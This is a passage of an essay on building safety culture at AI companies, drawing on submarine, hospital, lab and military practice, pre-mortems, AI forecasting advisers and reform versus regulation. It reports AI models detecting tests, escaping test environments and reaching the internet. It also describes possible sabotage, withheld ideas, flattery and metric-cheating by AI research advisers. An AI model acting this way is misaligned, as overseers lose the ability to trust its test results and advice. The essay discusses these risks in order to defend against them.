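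Arnold treated eight years as a rough minimum for a change of this kind. Judging by the veterans' hospitals, teams can improve measurably in a year or two if the change is narrow enough. Eight years may be realistic for changing how thousands of people think about their work, but a company can make its most dangerous procedures safer sooner than that.

### Why some changes took hold

SUBSAFE's auditors examine the evidence for individual parts, while Ontario relied on hospitals to report their own compliance. If an AI company counts completed safety reviews, its staff will complete them, but the company will still have to check a sample to see whether the reviewers could have found a problem.

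The successful programmes also gave people time. The veterans' hospitals cancelled a day of surgery, whereas Thresher's shipyard tested only as many joints as it could without causing a delay. SUBSAFE can be strict because its scope is small. If it applied the same standard to every part of a submarine, the yards would face constant pressure to grant exceptions.

All of these programmes need continual upkeep. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of SUBSAFE because it was worried that discipline was slipping, and the next year it created an independent safety office. By then few of the people doing the work would have remembered the Thresher, so the Navy teaches its workforce about it every year.

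These explanations are sensible guesses rather than a proven method, because they come from a handful of cases and organisations seldom publish reports on programmes that were quietly abandoned.

### Rules that trained people skip

Biological laboratories resemble AI companies more than hospitals do, because highly educated people do research there on things that could escape. Arnold asked people in the field about their safety practices. They described rules that seemed far too strict, such as washing your hands for 15 minutes after getting something on them. Laboratory workers usually know what they are handling and how dangerous it is, so they conclude that the rule exists to protect the institution from blame, and they stop taking it seriously.

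The habit then spreads to rules that matter. Staff at the high-security virus laboratory put off changing the filters in their protective suits. They also delayed replacing the ultraviolet lamps and often worked through the night to finish experiments.

Such stories are second-hand, but hospitals provide firmer evidence. Vicki Erasmus and colleagues (2010) reviewed 96 studies of whether hospital staff cleaned their hands when the guidelines required it. The median compliance rate was 40%, and doctors did worse than nurses. The staff knew about germs, but they were busy and almost never saw the infection that a particular lapse had caused.

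Even SUBSAFE's insistence on evidence doesn't fully solve this, because people can fake evidence. The chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel for Navy submarines between 1985 and 2017. She later told investigators that she thought it was stupid to require one of the tests at −100°F (−73°C).

Arnold suggests separating the rules that are definitely important from those that mainly protect the institution. An AI company could do this by asking the people who follow each rule what it prevents. If nobody can answer, the company should explain the rule or drop it. But the people who find a rule annoying shouldn't have the final say, because the metallurgist would have voted to drop a test that the Navy wanted.

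Outside regulation has the same weakness. Arnold would welcome rules that slowed AI down but expects pointless rules to cause a backlash and doubts that even the best regulation would make a company careful enough.

### What an AI company can borrow

People understand the hazards of submarines, airliners and operating theatres. Engineers know how much pressure a pipe must withstand, and the pipe doesn't behave differently during an inspection. AI models are getting better at detecting tests and may act differently afterwards, as Robinson warns. They are also getting better at breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. An AI safety programme therefore has to allow for a model that may work against it.

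The technology in these fields also changes slowly. A submarine serves for decades, so the Navy can learn from one ship and apply the lesson to the next. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the evidence it gathered about the old one may not apply to the new one.

The older methods can still help with much of the ordinary work at an AI company, such as deciding which computers a test can reach, who holds the passwords and what evidence a team needs before restarting after an incident. A company could treat every route out of a test environment as the Navy treats a pipe joint, and refuse to start the test until someone produces evidence that the route is closed. This might well have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet in July.

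AI developers can also get frequent feedback on some model behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. If the company changed its training, about 3,000 runs before the change and 3,000 after would usually be enough to tell whether that rate had halved. A nuclear plant can't rehearse an accident thousands of times in a week with its real equipment. But the result would show only how the model behaves in tests, and the rate could also fall because the model had learned to recognise them.

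Robinson doesn't expect borrowed methods to be enough. Mint reports that, before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Experts from a nuclear plant could help a company contain a model and respond when something goes wrong, but they couldn't tell the company whether the model is trying to deceive them.

### Reform takes years

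The Navy wrote SUBSAFE's main requirements within eight months, but it was still correcting the programme two decades later. Nuclear plants also took a long time to improve. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American operators founded a body that inspects each plant, with many of its inspectors borrowed from other plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s.

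AI is moving faster than that. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WSOC-TV reports. If that pace held, an eight-year reform like the one at Genesis would span as much progress as 16 years at the old pace. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the equivalent is about 10 to 24 years.

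A three-year reform would span six years' worth of progress at the old speed, or 14 years' worth if the pace kept doubling every year (2 + 4 + 8). One year's increase doesn't establish a trend, and progress on well-specified tasks isn't the same as progress towards danger. But even at a constant pace, a company that starts a reform now will finish it with far more capable models than the ones it planned the reform for.

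Speed also makes reform harder to start. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight to change its thinking, but found this almost impossible because everything was moving so fast.

AI companies have one advantage over old hospitals and shipyards, because most of their staff arrived recently and have few habits to unlearn. A company could hire teachers from aviation or the nuclear industry to train newcomers in a stricter way of working from their first week. It could also change a narrow procedure quickly, as OpenAI did when it made pausing the default after certain alarms. A safety culture takes longer to build, because people have to see colleagues stop work and lose time over a false alarm without harming their careers. If a company expects dangerous capabilities in two years and needs three to build that culture, it will have to slow down or rely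 on a few strict rules until the culture is in place.

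## Small steps that can be tested, and whether they are enough

A company that can't finish its reforms before it needs them should start with changes that are useful on their own. Karl Weick recommended this approach for social problems in *Small Wins* (1984). He thought the common tactic of describing a problem as enormous to spur people into action could backfire, because people under great stress notice less and fall back on the responses they learned first.

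A small win is a finished, visible result of moderate importance. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He began with water pollution because an obscure 80-year-old law let him act against cities. He announced five major lawsuits on the agency's first day. Quick results like these attract allies and make the next step easier.

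Weick illustrates another advantage of small steps with a fable about someone who is counting a thousand sheets of paper and loses count at every interruption. If they count in a single run, an interruption can make them recount 999 sheets. If they make stacks of 100, they have to recount at most 108 items (nine stacks and 99 loose sheets). If they also divide each hundred into stacks of ten, they have to recount at most 27. Reforms at an AI company are also interrupted, by launches, reorganisations and departing executives, so each step should be worth having even if the next one never happens.

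Weick chose successes as his examples, so we can't learn from them how often small wins lead nowhere. He also warned that small wins seldom form a straight line towards a goal, because each one changes the situation for the next. A study he cites of five DuPont rayon plants suggests a further limit. Minor technical changes accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in production costs, but ten to fifteen years after a major change, the plants had almost run out of minor improvements. An AI company may also run out of small improvements if it never changes anything large, such as who can stop a training run.

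### Five steps for an AI company

The steps below combine practices from several fields. No company is known to have tried the whole sequence, and the costs are rough guesses.

| Step | Cost | Test for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Name one owner for every major decision | A few days of executives' time | Pick ten decisions from the past year and ask several people who made each one. Their answers should match |
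| Write forecasts before each decision | About an hour each for ten people | Read the dated forecasts for a random sample of decisions, and score those that events have settled |
| Send anonymous staff estimates of risk to the board | 15 minutes per person each quarter | Run the survey, deliver the results directly and check the board's minutes for a discussion of them |
| Review every near miss | About ten days of staff time per event | Choose events from the raw logs, then check that each has a review and that the promised repair works |
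| Rehearse a pause | Perhaps a day of lost training a year | Choose the moment without warning, and time how long the work takes to stop |

A forecast is more useful if a named person has to act on it, and a later review can compare it with what happened. A rehearsal shows whether the person responsible for a decision can stop the work. These steps support each other, but a company should take them in whatever order it can. After a frightening incident, executives may agree to a rehearsal that they refused a month earlier.

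Before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the leaders handling the incident could have written down how likely they thought agents were to reach the internet again within two weeks. They would have learned within days whether it had happened. If they had written 2%, they would have seen that they were overconfident. At 20%, they would have asked why they were restarting.

The staff survey would take 3,000 technical employees about 3,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of one and a half full-time people. It should cover both how dangerous staff think AI is and whether they think the company's work makes the world safer, since selective hiring may distort the second belief more. The rehearsal costs the most, but a company can begin with a small training run. Anthropic could also rehearse the decisions and messages involved before its next pretraining run starts, when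 there is no large run to interrupt.

Staff can pass weak versions of all these tests with paperwork alone, as some of Ontario's surgical teams may have done with their checklist. The outsider therefore has to choose what to sample and when.

### Imagining failure in advance

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down possible reasons before anyone speaks. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. In one of his examples, a previously silent member of a team building software for planning air campaigns pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers knew a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

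Klein's Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*, is the source of the often-quoted claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The article cites a 1989 study for this figure. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

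Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 programme managers and engineers to small teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a pre-mortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges, who didn't know which method a team had used, found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the pre-mortem teams' lists. Those teams were also more likely to find the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

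In another experiment, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps only if they were overconfident. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and was enthusiastic about them. But the reviewers were assessing a practice of their own industry.

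The method may also encourage excuses. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) found that people blamed imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. Staff at an AI company might imagine a foreign government stealing a model but not their own team dismissing an alert. A chair could require everyone to include at least one cause that their own team controls.

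### Reviews and records

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. Soldiers compare what they meant to do with what happened, work out why the two differed and agree what to do next time. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of such reviews and found that the reviews improved performance by about 25% on average.

The reviews should include successes. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi studied Israeli soldiers learning to navigate, and reported in 2005 that those who discussed both successes and mistakes improved more than those who discussed only mistakes. This matters for AI companies because a bad decision about catastrophic risk usually looks like a success. But soldiers soon learn whether they reached the right hill, so reviews probably work less well when people can't tell whether a decision was good.

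There is much less evidence that decision records improve decisions. The best argument for them is that people can't learn that they were wrong if they misremember what they expected. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

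Written records also have drawbacks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems in government, worried that the results would leak and that participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They held theirs in a trusted group and wrote nothing down. A company that California is suing has an even stronger reason to avoid records. But a court held a lack of records against Boeing's directors, and a company that keeps none can't show an evaluator how it decided. A short dated note with a forecast, the main reasons and the strongest objection would preserve most of what people need in order to learn from the decision, without recording who said what.

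### A demanding list and a modest one

These practices would make a company better, but not necessarily good enough. In 2017 an AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, what a good project to build AI with human-level general abilities would look like. He answered in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which grades six qualities of such a project on a scale that starts at "token".

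| Quality | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control rejects the whole idea of alignment | Every board member fully understands the difficulty and danger |
| Secrecy about research | People can decline to publish, at some cost to themselves | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people see only what they need |
| Security | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government can't quietly steal the work without unusual effort |
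| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship | Leaders put not harming humanity first, and are committed to everyone's long-term good |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI won't automatically do what they want | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects the work to be terribly hard |
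| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The standard is high because Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, a project would have a powerful AI it could not yet use safely, and that anyone who stole the AI during that time and removed its restraints could destroy the world. He also thought a project was only as good as its weakest part. For example, merging a secretive team with an open one produces an open organisation with a secretive team inside it.

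Frontier companies have improved on some of these qualities since 2017. They keep more of their methods secret, and Anthropic has delayed training to protect its weights. But none has a two-year lead, if Amodei is right that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other. A company could try to gain that lead by racing harder, but this would increase the danger.

Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer" because nobody can write instructions for acquiring it, and people who lack it can't recognise it in others. He thought a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he wouldn't entirely rule out the researcher Paul Christiano. Outsiders can't check a standard that depends on the judgement of the person who set it. A board could instead have experts hide serious flaws in a safety plan and see which candidates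 for technical leader find them. This cruder test would rule out some unsuitable people, but it would only show whether candidates can find the kinds of flaw that the experts understand.

Holden Karnofsky, who has long written about AI risk and funded work to reduce it, made a more modest list in *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes. He wrote that more than one company had already made a serious effort at each item. He wants companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell about a dangerous one, and what they would do with AI systems that could do most human work. He says they can practise on hard choices they already face, such as whether to publish a discovery. He also wants them to hire people and accept investors who will support costly decisions, and to adopt a legal structure that permits such decisions.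 Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and owned shares in both.

Companies have since done much of what Karnofsky suggested, including setting up unusual boards and publishing safety frameworks, but the Hugging Face breach still happened. He also thought commitments should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough, and this leaves room for failure. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, which shows that such commitments may mean little when they become hard to keep.

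### AI systems as advisers

Companies may improve their judgement faster by consulting AI systems. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that another company, Mantic, has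 worked for the British government.

Executives need harder kinds of forecasts than these contests test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens. Even a correct answer can mislead, because the condition may be a sign of danger rather than a cause of it.

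Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 models are dangerous, and that it delays 8 of those and 9 of the safe ones. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing an accident, which a delay cuts to 10%. The chance of an accident is then 4.7% for a delayed model (8/17 × 10%) and about 0.5% for one released on time (2/83 × 20%). Accidents are about ten times as likely after a delay, even though a delay halves a dangerous model's chance of causing one. An executive who asked only for conditional forecasts might conclude that the company should never delay.

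The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what effect the change had. Nobody can replay a real release, so an AI adviser would have to estimate how dangerous each model was before the company decided whether to release it.

Forecasts about AI itself have been especially poor. Astral Codex Ten notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) within the year, but AI then solved one.

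### Choosing experiments

AI systems may be more useful for deciding what to test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the outcome. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

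The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it could reach a given score with less than half the computing time. The plausible range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These results came from problems with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, although chance could explain a drop that size in such a small sample. The models were also worse than people at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated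 an experiment to check its result. An adviser with this habit might recommend a release because one safety test happened to go well.

When Jaffe and Sherburn forced a version of Claude Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one. The written predictions may not be the reason, because the model also had more time to read and think, and the difference could be due to chance.

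*TasteVal* doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by having models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. The researchers' preferences may be wrong, but for now a company has much better evidence for trusting an AI's advice on how to run a test than on which dangers to study.

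### When the adviser is part of the problem

A company that asks its best AI system whether a new model is safe may be asking the new model itself or a closely related one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several ways alignment research done by AI could go wrong. A power-seeking model might sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas, and even a model that isn't seeking power might flatter its users or cheat on the measure they use to judge it.

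Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of work and checking the process that produced it. People usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do the job well. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they must rely more on checking the work itself. Checking is fairly easy for a prediction that an experiment will soon settle, but much harder for a long argument that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. Even a good record on ordinary questions wouldn't rule out deception on the one question that decides whether the company runs the model.

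A company could consult an older model or a competitor's instead. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee an independent view. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, their AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

Consulting more copies of the same model adds little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred copies are as good as 1.1 independent advisers. If the errors of four models from different developers have a correlation of 0.5, the four are as good as 1.6. Hindustan Times reports that one technique the best forecasting systems use is to have models from different companies debate the answer. If every AI company used the same adviser, they could all make the same mistake at the same time.

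Executives may also ignore good advice. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts well may be harder than producing them. Google's managers largely ignored an accurate prediction market. An AI adviser, too, will have only as much authority as executives give it.

When advice is easy to get, executives may be tempted to keep asking until they get the answer they want. If each new wording of a question has an independent 20% chance of producing a reassuring forecast, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one. A company should therefore choose the question and the models in advance and keep every answer. Executives should be free to overrule the advice, as long as they write down why.

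### Reform from inside or restraint from outside

People who favour gradual reform argue that any reduction in risk is worth having. A few well-placed people can sometimes achieve one, as Saunders and his colleagues did when they persuaded OpenAI to strengthen its Preparedness Framework. Companies are building powerful AI now, and nobody knows when or whether governments will restrain them.

Critics reply that the companies are so far below the necessary standard that small improvements hardly matter. Yudkowsky describes the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle:

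chance of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *x* stands for the overall quality of a project. Raising it from −6 to −5 increases the chance of success from 0.25% to 0.67%, while raising it from −1 to 0 increases the chance from 27% to 50%, a gain about 55 times as large. But a company has to get through the flat part of the curve to reach the steep part, so the early steps are worthwhile if many more will follow. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where companies are on the curve and how far they can climb in the time available.

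Critics also worry that reform makes dangerous companies look respectable, which could make outside restraint less likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10% without outside restraint and 2% with it, and the chance of restraint is 30%. The overall risk is then 7.6%. If reform lowers the risk from unrestrained companies to 8%, it does net harm only if it also reduces the chance of restraint to below about 7%. But if reform lowers that risk only to 9.8%, reducing the chance of restraint to 28% is enough to cancel the benefit. Cosmetic reforms are therefore the most likely to do harm.

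The evidence on whether reform helps or hinders government action is mixed. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, and they were already doing so voluntarily, which may have made the law easier to pass. But when the state sued OpenAI, the company cited the outside investigation of its breach in its defence.

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a coordinated worldwide halt in the race to superintelligence. They argue that the heads of AI companies should have no veto over it. They expect that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and perhaps replace him, and that if he succeeded, another developer would continue.

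Other people think a leading company should close anyway and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be a much more convincing warning than an essay. The company could also spend its remaining money on safety research and negotiating common limits. Sceptics reply that the public might think a loss-making company was looking for an excuse to close, and that its customers and researchers would go to its rivals. A closure would therefore do the most good if it prompted governments to act.

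To make their case, reformers would have to show that a company's procedures had stopped something valuable when there had been no accident and the public wasn't watching. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, but the company made it under intense scrutiny after the breach. Reformers would also have to show that companies can become safe enough, not just safer, before the most dangerous models arrive.

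Supporters of restraint would have to show that governments can stop every developer who matters, including those in rival countries. Yudkowsky himself once doubted this, saying in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that even a handful of major governments couldn't prevent someone else from building the technology unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. Supporters would also need evidence that tolerating reform delays restraint. And they would have to explain why officials would judge the danger better than companies do, since NASA, a government agency, launched Challenger and turned down the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing.
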